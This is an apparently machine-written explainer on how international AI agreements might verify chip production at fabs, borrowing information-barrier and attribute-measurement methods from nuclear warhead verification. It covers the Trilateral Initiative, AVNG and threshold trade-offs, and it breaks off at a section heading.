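# Information Barriers and Jointly Authenticated Equipment for Monitoring Chip Fabs

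## What a fab monitor would need to report and what the fab must hide

Semiconductor fabrication plants, or fabs, make computer chips. The largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips that only a few fabs can produce, and several research groups have proposed that an international agreement on AI should track those chips from the factory onwards. A state that joined such an agreement would have to show how many AI chips it makes. But its fabs hold manufacturing secrets that competitors would pay a great deal for, and those competitors may well be based in the state that wants to check the number.

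Nuclear weapons laboratories worked for decades on a similar problem. They wanted a foreign inspector to be able to confirm that an object was a warhead without learning how to build one. They developed the information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that lets an instrument show agreed outputs and nothing else. A proposed version for fabs might report a count of wafers and confirm that each machine is the one on the list, while hiding everything else about the process.

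The host party is the state or company that owns the monitored site and wants to protect its secrets. The monitoring party is the state or body that checks the host's declaration, which is a formal statement of what the host has or produces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) calls these roles Prover and Verifier, and notes that under some agreements a state holds both at once. Such a state will probably moderate its demands for access, since foreign inspectors could get the same access to its own sites.

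A declaration's contents depend on the treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which states notify an international organisation of their cutting-edge AI chips, with locations, specifications and unique identifiers, and of the machines that make them. For a fab, this would mean two lists, one of tools and one of products.

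The host would often be a company. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm that makes chips designed by other companies, produces around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips in AI hardware, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Taiwan's status complicates any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

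### How a leading-edge chip is made

Fabrication starts with a wafer, a silicon disc that is 300 millimetres across in modern fabs. The fab builds circuits on it in layers, and each layer takes a similar round of operations. A deposition tool lays down a thin film of material, and another machine coats the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The wafer then goes into a lithography machine, which is essentially a projector. According to *Lithography principles*, by the Dutch manufacturer ASML, light passes through a mask that carries the pattern, the optics shrink the image onto the wafer, and the machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. An exposure is one pass of a wafer through the machine to print one pattern.

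A developer then washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film beneath. For some layers, the fab fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. It then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. Measurement and inspection tools check the wafer throughout. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* says the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months from design to production.

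Lithography is the step that outsiders know most about, because so few companies make the machines. Only ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser features, but a fab can make up some of the difference by exposing the same layer several times. In *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), Fedasiuk and Torres report that a modern 7-nanometre-class chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. A fab with only DUV machines must double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical steps.

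After the last layer, the wafer holds an array of identical dies, each of which can become a chip. Fabs usually run electrical tests on the dies while they are still on the wafer. Dicing then cuts the wafer apart, and packaging puts each die into a protective housing with electrical connections. ITWissen.info places another round of testing between these two steps. Laser tools mark serial numbers on the pieces, according to the laser maker TRUMPF, and a final inspection follows. For an AI chip, packaging also joins the logic die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which other companies make in other fabs. A working AI chip, which is what a treaty's parties would want to count, therefore does not exist until packaging, which may happen at a different site from the fab that made the die.

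A monitor could count wafers or chips at a few points in this sequence. Blank wafers enter through the fab's gates, and finished wafers leave through them. Inside, every wafer must return to a lithography machine dozens of times. These machines are few, large and easy to recognize; an EUV machine costs $150 million to $400 million and has over 100,000 parts. Deposition and etching tools also handle wafers, but there are many more of them. Later, packaged chips can carry serial numbers.

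### What the fab keeps secret

*Securing Fab Data from IP Protection to Vendor Governance*, published by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, lists sensitive material that includes design and layout files, process recipes, measurement parameters, equipment telemetry, records of engineering changes, yield models and supplier datasets. Some of these would be very closely related to anything a monitor measured.

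A recipe is the set of settings a tool uses for one process step: temperatures, gas flows, timings and doses. The process flow, which is the number and order of the steps, is a separate secret and nearly as valuable, because a rival who had it could skip much of the trial and error. Foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) guard both, even when customers want information that depends on them. TechInsights, an analysis firm, describes a foundry whose customers were asking for the carbon footprint of their chips. The calculation depended on recipes and process flows, which the foundry was reluctant to share. A request for a production count is similar, because the count itself is harmless but has to be derived from sensitive data.

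Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It reveals a fab's costs to competitors and shows rival governments how many usable chips a country's fabs can deliver. Outsiders currently have to guess at it. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that yields at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, may be as low as 20 percent on its 5-nanometre process. Defect data reveal more than yield because they show where on the wafer, and at which step, the process fails. Many engineering managers treat manufacturing data as highly confidential, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Sharing Secure Chip Data For Analytics*, and the same data can show a factory's uptime and its throughput, which is roughly what a monitoring party would be asking about.

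Customers' designs differ from the fab's other secrets because the host does not own them. Cimetrix's *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* notes that nearly all chipmakers use outside foundries and packaging houses, and must give them highly proprietary layout files. A foundry that let a foreign instrument image its wafers would risk exposing the designs of companies that never signed the treaty.

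Fabs already share some of this information. Equipment makers have long received data from their own tools to help with start-up and fault-finding. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* reports that for processes below 10 nanometres, fabs now have to work with equipment vendors and material suppliers to raise yields. But a fab chooses its vendors and can drop them if they misuse its data, and it could do neither with a rival state's inspectors.

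A count often can't be interpreted without one of the fab's secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor reports that a lithography machine made 2.4 million exposures in a year, about the theoretical ceiling that Fedasiuk and Torres give for a common DUV model. If each wafer needs 80 exposures, that is enough for 30,000 wafers. If each needs 110, it is enough for fewer than 22,000. The monitoring party can't tell which is right without knowing the number of exposures per wafer, which is part of the fab's secret process flow.

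Yield causes the same problem at the other end of the production line. Ten thousand wafers with 60 large dies each (again, illustrative figures) give 120,000 working chips at a yield of 20 percent and 480,000 at 80 percent. Counting only the chips that pass the final test avoids the need for a yield figure, but the monitoring party must trust the host's claim that the rejected dies were scrap.

### Three routes to hidden production

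What a monitor must report also depends on how a host might cheat. Baker's Appendix G describes three ways a state could secretly produce AI chips and pairs each with detection methods, mostly borrowed from nuclear arms control. Baker presents the scheme as a demonstration that such checks could work, not as a policy suggestion.

The simplest way to cheat is to declare every machine truthfully and lie about how much they make. To detect this, Baker lists instruments on the chip-making machines, or on their power systems, that track production levels. The monitoring party would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and run portal monitoring, which continuously checks everything that enters or leaves a site through its gates. A monitor inside a declared fab suits this case well, since the machines are known and only their output is in dispute.

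The host could also report the right number of wafers but lie about what is on them, a variant of this route that Baker does not separate out. The same manufacturing processes produce both smartphone chips and AI chips. Scher and colleagues say in one passage that monitoring chip production is complicated because a chip's function is hard to discern from its outward characteristics, and in another that AI chips are easy to tell apart because of their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Both can be true at different points in the production line. The memory is added only at packaging. Before that, the distinguishing feature is the circuit layout, which the customer wants hidden. A monitor in the wafer fab would therefore need some way to confirm the product type without looking at the design.

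A host could also hide machines inside a declared fab, where instruments attached to the declared lithography machines would not detect them. Baker proposes inspections for extra machines, checks of the building against its declared layout to find secret rooms, scrutiny of purchases, and portal monitoring for chips going out and machine parts coming in. Monitoring equipment inside the fab's perimeter can therefore help if it covers the gates and confirms each tool's identity as well as counting wafers. The manufacturing process may also help reveal a hidden lithography machine, because its wafers still need deposition and etching. Unless the host has hidden an entire line, those wafers have to pass through declared tools.

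Monitors in declared fabs can't detect a fab that the host builds in secret. To find one, Baker relies on satellites and other national intelligence, the sales records of equipment and material suppliers, and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site on demand. The nuclear record gives reason to take secret construction seriously, whether or not its other lessons apply to chips. IAEA safeguards originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker finds that the agency learned of such sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence services.

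ASML's monopoly on EUV machines gives only partial assurance against secret fabs, though proposals for AI agreements tend to assume that nobody could equip one without ASML. SMIC made and sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 without any EUV machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres put China's stock of DUV machines at several hundred. Ruling out a secret fab in such a country means accounting for where all of those machines are.

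Baker judges that the scheme as a whole appears capable of catching each attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time. It combines in-line instruments, searches for undeclared machines, checks on diverted chips and a waiting period before anyone destroys old chips. No trial supports the 90 percent figure. It depends partly on the in-line instruments, which the appendix names but does not describe. Baker's cost estimate also depends on them. It assumes that inspectors can verify production levels without interrupting production, for instance by monitoring what goes into and comes out of the machines, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

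### What proposed agreements ask of fabs

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, included fab inspections among ten verification methods. Inspectors would determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind. They might estimate the fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and they might check a sample of partly made chips for any governance features the agreement requires. On trade secrets, Wasil and colleagues say only that inspectors may receive limited access.

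A ceiling based on machine numbers needs very little access, but it is so loose that a host could stay under it while producing many times what it declared. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 suitable DUV machines Chinese buyers acquired in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre-class wafers. Huawei, the main customer for SMIC's advanced chips, aims for 1.6 million logic dies in 2026, which would take far fewer wafers because each wafer holds dozens of large dies.

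Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate all new cutting-edge AI chips, which makes the factory a convenient place to begin tracking. They call for physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs to check that a plant has the capacity it claims, builds in any agreed on-chip features and does no unauthorised production. This would involve human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They also argue that access can often stand in for technology that is not ready yet. In a fab, that access can expose how the host makes its chips, because a camera that can follow wafers from tool to tool can also record the order of the steps.

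*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures: watching for new fabs, controlling equipment and materials, inspecting plants, and shutting some down if necessary, with satellite images and electricity monitoring as proof. It gives two examples of rules that inspectors might verify, a maximum number of chips and a requirement that a fab make only authorised designs. The second is much harder on the host, because someone has to compare the pattern on the wafer with an approved pattern.

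The fullest treaty text is the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose Article VI covers chip production. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of every facility that makes or could make AI chips, and would track new chips until operators install them in declared data centres. Monitoring would start with fabrication and cover the logic chips, high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and assembly. The coalition's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, could also cap annual production. The article's second paragraph, probably the most consequential for a host, halts AI chip production wherever tracking is not feasible or not in place. A fab owner who refused every monitor would therefore have to stop making AI chips, so an instrument that protected the owner's secrets would be very useful to the owner as well as to the inspectors.

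How exact the counting would have to be depends on the size of the violation the monitor must detect. The draft forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, the H100 being an Nvidia data-centre chip. Baker's calculation of inspection costs assumes a much larger violation, of 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. If, for illustration, a wafer holds 60 dies and half of them work, 10,000 chips take more than 330 wafers, and 17 chips take less than one. A monitor meant to detect the larger violation could miscount by a few wafers a week without much harm. To detect the smaller one, it would have to account for almost every wafer, though later checks at packaging might still catch a missing one, since a bare die is unusable without memory and a package.

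Article VI says little about how a monitor would do any of this, except for a bracketed note that "the monitoring methods would also need to be described in an Annex", which nobody has written. Researchers have given more thought to the engineering of data-centre monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps and power sensors that would check how operators use AI chips, and lists the research each device still needs. It acknowledges that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The fab provisions of the agreement proposals contain nothing comparable. None of them includes a design for a fab information barrier or reports that anyone has built one.

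Governments also do not seem to be moving towards opening their fabs. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and two measures from November 2026 point towards tighter control and, as reported, offer rivals no access to fabs. A US rule requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain American licences for advanced chips, because the US government sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). In the San Francisco Declaration, the United States, South Korea, Japan and other allies promised to do more to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, according to 박's news report *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (2026).

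Foreign engineers already work inside Chinese fabs on commercial terms. The more advanced DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often provides it on site. Fedasiuk and Torres want the United States and its allies to end those visits for any machine that can produce near-frontier chips.

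## Agreed attributes and the barriers that enforce them

An instrument that measures the plutonium in a sealed container collects enough data for a physicist to learn something about how to build a bomb. American and Russian weapons laboratories let the instrument collect this secret data but showed the inspector only the answers to a few questions that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

### From a secret measurement to a yes or no

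An attribute is an agreed, non-secret fact that an instrument derives from a secret measurement. For nuclear material, *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, defines it as an agreed parameter that describes mass or composition when secrecy rules forbid stating the real values. The instrument usually compares its measurement with a threshold and gives a yes or a no. If the attribute is "mass above 2 kg" and the instrument measures 2.31 kg, the inspector sees the yes but never the reading. In a fab, an attribute might be "no more than 5,000 wafers left this line in March" (an invented example), even if the instrument had to read confidential machine logs to check it.

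According to Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, an attribute should help separate the items an agreement covers from those it doesn't, and an instrument should be able to measure it in a reasonable time while exposing as little else as possible. Negotiators must also be able to discuss it, which rules out any property whose very existence is secret. A gallium test looked attractive because weapon makers are publicly known to add gallium to plutonium to stabilise the metal. Johnson reports that the designers dropped the idea after trial measurements found no unambiguous sign of gallium in plutonium known to contain it.

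The measurements are fairly standard. Plutonium isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a high-purity germanium detector can separate these energies finely enough to tell one isotope from another. Weapons plutonium contains little plutonium-240, so the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 distinguishes it from most of the plutonium in spent reactor fuel.

Mass takes two detectors. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously, and a gram of the isotope gives off about 1,020 neutrons a second, according to Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. From these three rates, software can solve for three unknowns: the rate of spontaneous fission, the extra fissions that the neutrons set off inside the item, and the neutrons that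 come from reactions with light elements such as oxygen. The rate of spontaneous fission gives the mass of plutonium-240, and the gamma-ray detector supplies the isotope's share of the whole:

total plutonium mass = plutonium-240 mass ÷ plutonium-240 share

If the counter measures 130 grams of plutonium-240, and that isotope makes up 6.5 percent of the plutonium (illustrative figures), the item holds 2 kg of plutonium. To light one green lamp, the instrument therefore has to determine the plutonium's mass and isotopic composition, both of which Russia classifies.

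### What the barrier does

In *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, Whiteson and MacArthur (1999) require an information barrier to hold back everything except the agreed outputs and to assure the inspector that those outputs accurately reflect the secret input. They admit that the two goals generally compete. Whatever hides data from an inspector also hides the evidence that the instrument is working properly.

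Encryption hides a measurement from anyone without the key, but the full measurement still exists, and anyone who gets the key or breaks the cipher can recover it, perhaps decades later. An attribute instrument leaves the inspector nothing to decrypt, because the raw data stay inside the enclosure and are lost when the power goes off. Designers may still use encryption behind a barrier, for example to protect the stored reference measurement that a template system needs.

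Unlike an information barrier, which controls data, managed access controls people. The host escorts visitors, covers sensitive objects and limits what anyone may carry in or out. NNSA, the US agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, tried managed access with Britain in a series of exercises. In 2002, staff at Burghfield, the British warhead plant, answered some of their American visitors' questions directly without revealing anything sensitive. At the American Pantex plant in 2006, the hosts gave scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees.

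An inspection would normally need both. Whiteson and MacArthur expect inspectors near the instrument to change clothes, submit to searches and leave behind even the film badges that record their radiation doses, since a badge is a crude detector outside the barrier. A 2008 exercise at Burghfield used no real barrier, so a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory performed a barrier's functions by hand. Britain and the United States could do that because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets. Two rivals would struggle to find someone whom both would allow to see the data and would believe.

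### Inside the instrument

The most detailed public design is for a system that Los Alamos National Laboratory and its partners built to show Russian experts in 2000. The operator places a sealed container inside a neutron counter, with germanium detectors alongside. Each detector feeds its own analyser, a small computer that turns raw pulses into a result such as an isotopic ratio. The analysers send their results to a computing block, which combines them where an attribute needs more than one and uses stored thresholds to produce a yes or no for each attribute. These answers pass through a data barrier to a panel outside the enclosure, where a green or red light shows each one.

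The data barrier lets only permitted signals through, and designers keep it simple so that both parties can check it. Six yes-or-no answers carry at most six bits, far less than a gamma-ray spectrum, which fills a long table of numbers. The operator can send very little in the other direction. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) specifies no keyboard, only switches that start a calibration, a background reading, a check of the neutron counter or a measurement.

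Secrets could also escape by unintended routes. Whiteson and MacArthur point to power cables, maintenance visits, and the radio waves, light and sound that equipment gives off. Metal enclosures and shielded cables contain the radio signals, and a filter protects the power line. Where possible, Whiteson and MacArthur would remove a leak altogether or find another way to get the same result. Their next choice is to block it with hardware or software. They rank rules for people last, because people make mistakes over a long inspection programme.

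They also warn against relying on a single strong barrier, since one fault would then expose everything. The Los Alamos instrument discards information at each stage. Its analyser uses only gamma rays between 630 and 670 kiloelectronvolts (keV, a unit of energy) to find the isotopic ratio. White (2012) explains in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that a mechanical iris in front of each germanium detector holds the count rate steady whatever the item. Each analyser handles only the data for its own measurements. A fault in the data barrier alone should therefore expose some processed results but not the raw spectrum.

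The instrument must also keep no measurement data after the inspectors leave. Its programs are stored on chips that the system can't rewrite, it has no hard drive, and all measurement data go into volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. This is practical because each measurement is independent of the others and takes about an hour. A fab monitor that counted wafers for a year would have to preserve its running total through power cuts, so its designers could not copy this feature unchanged.

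*Proposed Attribute Measurement System (AMS) with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Dransfield and colleagues, 2000) describes a circuit, called the security watchdog, that controls the instrument's power. It uses relays, so it has no chips or software to examine. If anyone opens a door to the enclosure, the relays cut power to everything else. A broken wire or a loose connector generally has the same effect, so most faults shut the instrument down. For extra assurance, before opening the door, the operator can press an emergency button and let the computers restart, which overwrites their memory.

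An inspector will also want to see the instrument measure something familiar, with all the data on view. The designers provided an open mode for this, which the container selects by pressing switches in the measurement chamber. An ordinary container presses both switches, and the power stays off while the door is open. A specially shaped container, reserved for unclassified test sources, presses only one, and the power returns after about 20 seconds. The watchdog connects to the analysers only through the power supply, so they receive no signal that marks an item as secret. Software rigged to behave well only during tests would have to detect a test some other way, perhaps from the radiation itself.

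The secrecy made faults hard to fix. Langner and colleagues report that two early prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, where nobody could see any diagnostic information, and that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested a private display, behind its own data barrier, that would show error codes only to the host.

### The Trilateral Initiative

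The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in September 1996. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo) gives one of the fuller public accounts of the project, whose final report is still confidential. Both countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons programmes needed, and the initiative aimed to place the surplus under permanent IAEA monitoring so that it could not return to weapons. The voluntary arrangements then in force allowed a state to withdraw its material at any time. The IAEA's normal instruments would also have shown inspectors design information that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to pass on.

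The three parties first had to decide how much to verify, and they chose to accept material in its classified form without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. Limiting the scheme to material that its owner had already processed to remove any secrets would have meant long delays and high costs. Both governments considered it too risky to follow warheads from the moment they came off their missiles.

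The working group then reviewed the possible measurement methods, starting with those the IAEA already used, and concluded that every one would reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. It settled on three attributes to be checked behind an information barrier: plutonium is present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, and the mass exceeds a minimum negotiated for each facility. The group gave uranium little attention. Göttsche and Kirchner explain that uranium is harder to measure because thin shielding can block the useful low-energy gamma rays from uranium-235, and because uranium emits far too few neutrons to count without an outside source to induce more.

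American experts demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. It combined different possible solutions and was meant to stimulate discussion. One analyser ran the IAEA's standard software on a Windows desktop computer, while another ran minimal software under MS-DOS. White notes that the United States never certified the prototype for use on sensitive items.

After six years and nearly 200 meetings, the working group reported that it found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. The Bush and Putin administrations closed the project in 2002 anyway. The United States had wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA failed to get Moscow's approval to negotiate an agreement. A separate US–Russian deal on disposing of plutonium, signed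 in 2000, had also drawn political attention away from the project.

The working group's verdict was somewhat generous. Cliff and colleagues list two questions that remained unanswered at the end: how an inspector could be sure that nobody had tampered with the equipment, and what the parties should do when an item failed.

### A warhead component at Los Alamos

The six-attribute instrument came about because Congress wanted assurance that plutonium to be stored at Mayak, in Russia, came from dismantled weapons. The US Defense Department was helping to pay for the storage facility, which would hold up to 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium. To show that an instrument could provide this assurance, the Americans measured one of their own pits in front of a Russian delegation.

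Sources disagree about the year of the demonstration. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*, a Livermore conference paper, gives August 2001, which is almost certainly a mistake. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* gives 16 August 2000, White gives 14 to 17 August 2000, and Johnson described the preparations at a conference in July 2000.

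The instrument tested six attributes:

| Attribute | Test |
|---|---|
| Plutonium is present | Gamma-ray peaks near 345, 645 and 658 keV stand clearly above background |
| Composition suits a weapon | Plutonium-240/plutonium-239 ratio is below 0.1 |
| Mass | More than 500 g |
| Age | Last chemical purification was before 1997 |
| Not an oxide | Surplus neutrons are below a set level, or a gamma-ray peak at 871 keV is missing |
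| Symmetry | Neutron readings around the item stay within 15 percent of their average |

Several of these tests are compromises. Weapon makers use plutonium metal, but Johnson explains that no radiation measurement can directly prove that an object of unknown shape is metal, so the instrument tested for signs of oxide instead. The ratio of 0.1 avoids referring to Russia's own definition of weapons-grade plutonium, which Russia treats as sensitive. The figure of 500 grams revealed nothing secret, because the United States had already declassified that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much.

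The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, then switched to secure mode for the pit. The pit passed all six tests. The Russian delegation chose one of the earlier samples to be measured again in secure mode, so that they could check the lights against the data they had already seen. The Americans also showed that the instrument shut down when someone tried to breach it.

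The United States trusted the barrier enough to put a real warhead component behind it with Russian officials in the room, which is strong evidence that a host can accept such a device. The evidence that an inspector can accept one is weaker. White says the designers documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but that is much weaker evidence than a Russian team taking it apart would be. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (June 2001) set out plans for a four-attribute version intended for the Russian storage facility.

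### AVNG at Sarov

Russia built the next instrument, AVNG (the N and G refer to neutrons and gamma rays). The project grew out of the Trilateral Initiative's specification and continued after the initiative ended. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), all three parties contributed to the initial design, the United States paid for the project, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built the instrument. The parties signed the contract in November 2001, and VNIIEF demonstrated the finished system in June 2009.

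AVNG tested the three Trilateral attributes, with the mass threshold set at 2 kg. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes a neutron counter with 164 tubes of helium-3 gas, large enough to hold a whole storage container, next to a germanium gamma-ray detector. American designs had put the electronics in shielded boxes, but the Russians put the entire instrument in a shielded room and ran fibre-optic cables to a control panel outside, which had a red and a green lamp for each attribute. AVNG also relied more than the American designs on software to control access to information. The software required the operator to calibrate the instrument and record the background before measuring anything.

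The open mode again depended on the container. Test sources came in containers with grooves cut into the sides, and the full display was available only when optical sensors recognised the grooves. Normal wear could not produce the grooves.

AVNG needed multi-kilogram plutonium sources of known composition, so Russia manufactured four. Livke, Hauck and colleagues, in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*, give their certified values. The correct lights follow from the thresholds:

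| Plutonium mass | Pu-240/Pu-239 ratio | Present | Above 2 kg | Ratio below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.994 kg | 0.072 | green | red | green |
| 3.477 kg | 0.072 | green | green | green |
| 0.999 kg | 0.254 | green | red | red |
| 2.006 kg | 0.107 | green | green | red |

During the three-day demonstration, AVNG stood in a secure area that the American observers never entered. They followed by telephone from a conference room and watched a video of each morning's work in the afternoon. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues explain in *AVNG System Demonstration* how the Americans checked that the video was genuine. They asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera, and they handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in that day's recording. At one point, they chose which source the Russians would measure next.

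The operators made seven assay measurements, six in open mode and one in secure mode. For the secure run, they filled in the groove on a test container so that the instrument would treat its contents as classified. They also measured a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. Kondratov and colleagues report that the lights were correct every time. The operators then opened the electronics room while the system was in secure mode, opened the neutron counter during a run, pressed the emergency button and switched off the main circuit breaker. AVNG shut down as designed. When they tried to calibrate it with an empty container, the calibration failed, as it should have.

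These were fairly easy cases because the operators measured the sources of 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with ratios of 0.07 and 0.25, which are all far from the thresholds. Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring the source that is almost at both thresholds, with 2.006 kg and a ratio of 0.107. *Testing the AVNG* reports that VNIIEF had tested the thresholds beforehand in both modes, but the demonstration itself provides little evidence of how often AVNG would misclassify a borderline item.

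### Where to put the threshold

Every measurement has some random error, so an item close to a threshold will sometimes land on the wrong side. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of passing depends on how many standard errors separate the item's true value from the threshold:

chance of passing = Φ((true mass − threshold) ÷ standard error)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As an illustration, if an item has a true mass of 2.1 kg, the threshold is 2 kg and the standard error is 0.1 kg, the item is one standard error above the threshold. Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the item passes about 84 percent of the time. A host that presented 100 such items would expect about 16 red lights, even though every item is above the threshold.

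In ordinary safeguards, this would be a minor nuisance, because the inspector would see a reading of 1.97 kg, give or take 0.1 kg, and conclude that nothing was wrong. Behind an information barrier, the inspector sees only a red light, and nobody can look at the data to find out whether noise or cheating caused it.

The parties can lower the threshold to 1.8 kg, so that the legitimate item passes 99.9 percent of the time. But a 1.9 kg item then passes 84 percent of the time, up from 16 percent. A host could also take 100 grams of plutonium from each of 100 items, 10 kg in total, and expect only two or three red lights. Johnson describes this as a trade-off between rejecting legitimate items and accepting bad ones, and leaves the choice to operational and political judgement.

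Random error falls with the square root of the counting time, so counting four times as long would halve it to 0.05 kg, and the 2.1 kg item would pass a 2 kg test about 98 percent of the time. But longer counting does not reduce errors that come from the object's shape or packaging. When Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2 kg plutonium sphere in a common type of storage container, the container alone raised the neutron count rate by 33 percent.

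A threshold is best placed in a gap where no real items fall. The isotopic ratio has such a gap, so Johnson accepted errors of perhaps 10 percent in it. The threshold of 0.1 is far from both American weapons plutonium and typical reactor plutonium, which is at about 0.25. Mass has no such gap unless the host's items are much heavier than the threshold. The two-kilogram balls Russia proposed would have been about the worst match for AVNG's 2 kg threshold, because a ball of exactly that mass would pass half the time. A very low threshold avoids false alarms, but Göttsche and Kirchner warn that a threshold too far from the real value no longer describes warheads specifically, which defeats the purpose of the test.

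### Consistent with the declaration

Johnson summed up the attribute approach as the duck test, by which something that looks, walks and quacks like a duck counts as a duck. The 3.477 kg source in the AVNG demonstration is a counterexample. It correctly turned all three lights green because it contained more than 2 kg of plutonium with a low enough ratio, but it was oxide powder that Russian chemists had extracted from spent power-reactor fuel, and it had never been part of a weapon.

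Attributes show that an item is consistent with a declaration, but not that it is the declared object or even the right kind of object. Testing more attributes rules out more alternatives, and the American tests for oxide and symmetry were included to detect material like that powder. This limitation mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative, since the parties had decided not to ask whether the material came from a warhead. Congress had asked that question about Mayak, and six green lights could make it more likely that the answer was yes but couldn't prove it.

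The measurements also depend on assumptions about what is inside the container. Göttsche and Kirchner point out that gamma rays from deep within plutonium rarely escape, so the measured isotopic ratio is that of the material near the surface. If the core has a different composition, the ratio is wrong for the item as a whole. The mass is then wrong too, because calculating it involves dividing by the plutonium-240 share.

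TRADS, an attribute system that Sandia National Laboratories developed in 1999, shows how large these errors can get. It estimates a minimum plutonium mass from gamma rays alone, assuming that the plutonium absorbs none of its own radiation and that any shielding is uniform. Göttsche and Kirchner cite a test on a solid ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239, for which TRADS gave 290 grams. At 600 keV, 2.4 mm of plutonium stops half of the gamma rays, and a ball of that mass has a radius of about 3 cm, so the detector detects few gamma rays from beneath the outer layer. The 290-gram estimate is correct as a minimum, but a threshold low enough for the ball to pass would also pass 300 grams of plutonium spread out in a thin sheet.

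Britain and the United States tested TRADS and many other techniques in joint measurement campaigns between 2001 and 2014, sometimes on real warheads and components. After the 2013 campaign, which used a realistic mock-up of a warhead, NNSA described the TRADS mass estimate as "crucially dependent on a specific set of assumptions" about the object.

The blind trials are the most informative. At Livermore in 2005, teams measured sealed objects without knowing what they were, then judged whether the results were consistent with a set of declarations, inconsistent with them, or neither. Each technique confirmed some attributes but not all. In Idaho in 2010, the teams tried five techniques that fire radiation into an object and record what comes back. None of the five correctly identified every object.

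It is particularly hard to establish that a material is absent. Verifying that a warhead has been dismantled could involve showing that no plutonium remains in the container that holds the explosives, but a detector may register nothing only because shielding is blocking the radiation. NNSA says such a result can give significant confidence but can't count as proof.

NNSA's answer is to combine measurement techniques, which it says can confirm a wide range of attributes, especially if some of the techniques fire radiation into the object. But techniques that do this expose workers to more radiation, and safety rules limit their use in weapons plants. NNSA also cautions that the combined measurements could release classified information, so a more convincing set of attributes requires the barrier to protect more information.

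## Counting wafers and chips

The instruments at Los Alamos and Sarov tested one container at a time and kept no data afterwards. A fab monitor would have to keep a total for months and check it against a declaration, so its designers would first need to choose what to count and where.

### Where a counter could go

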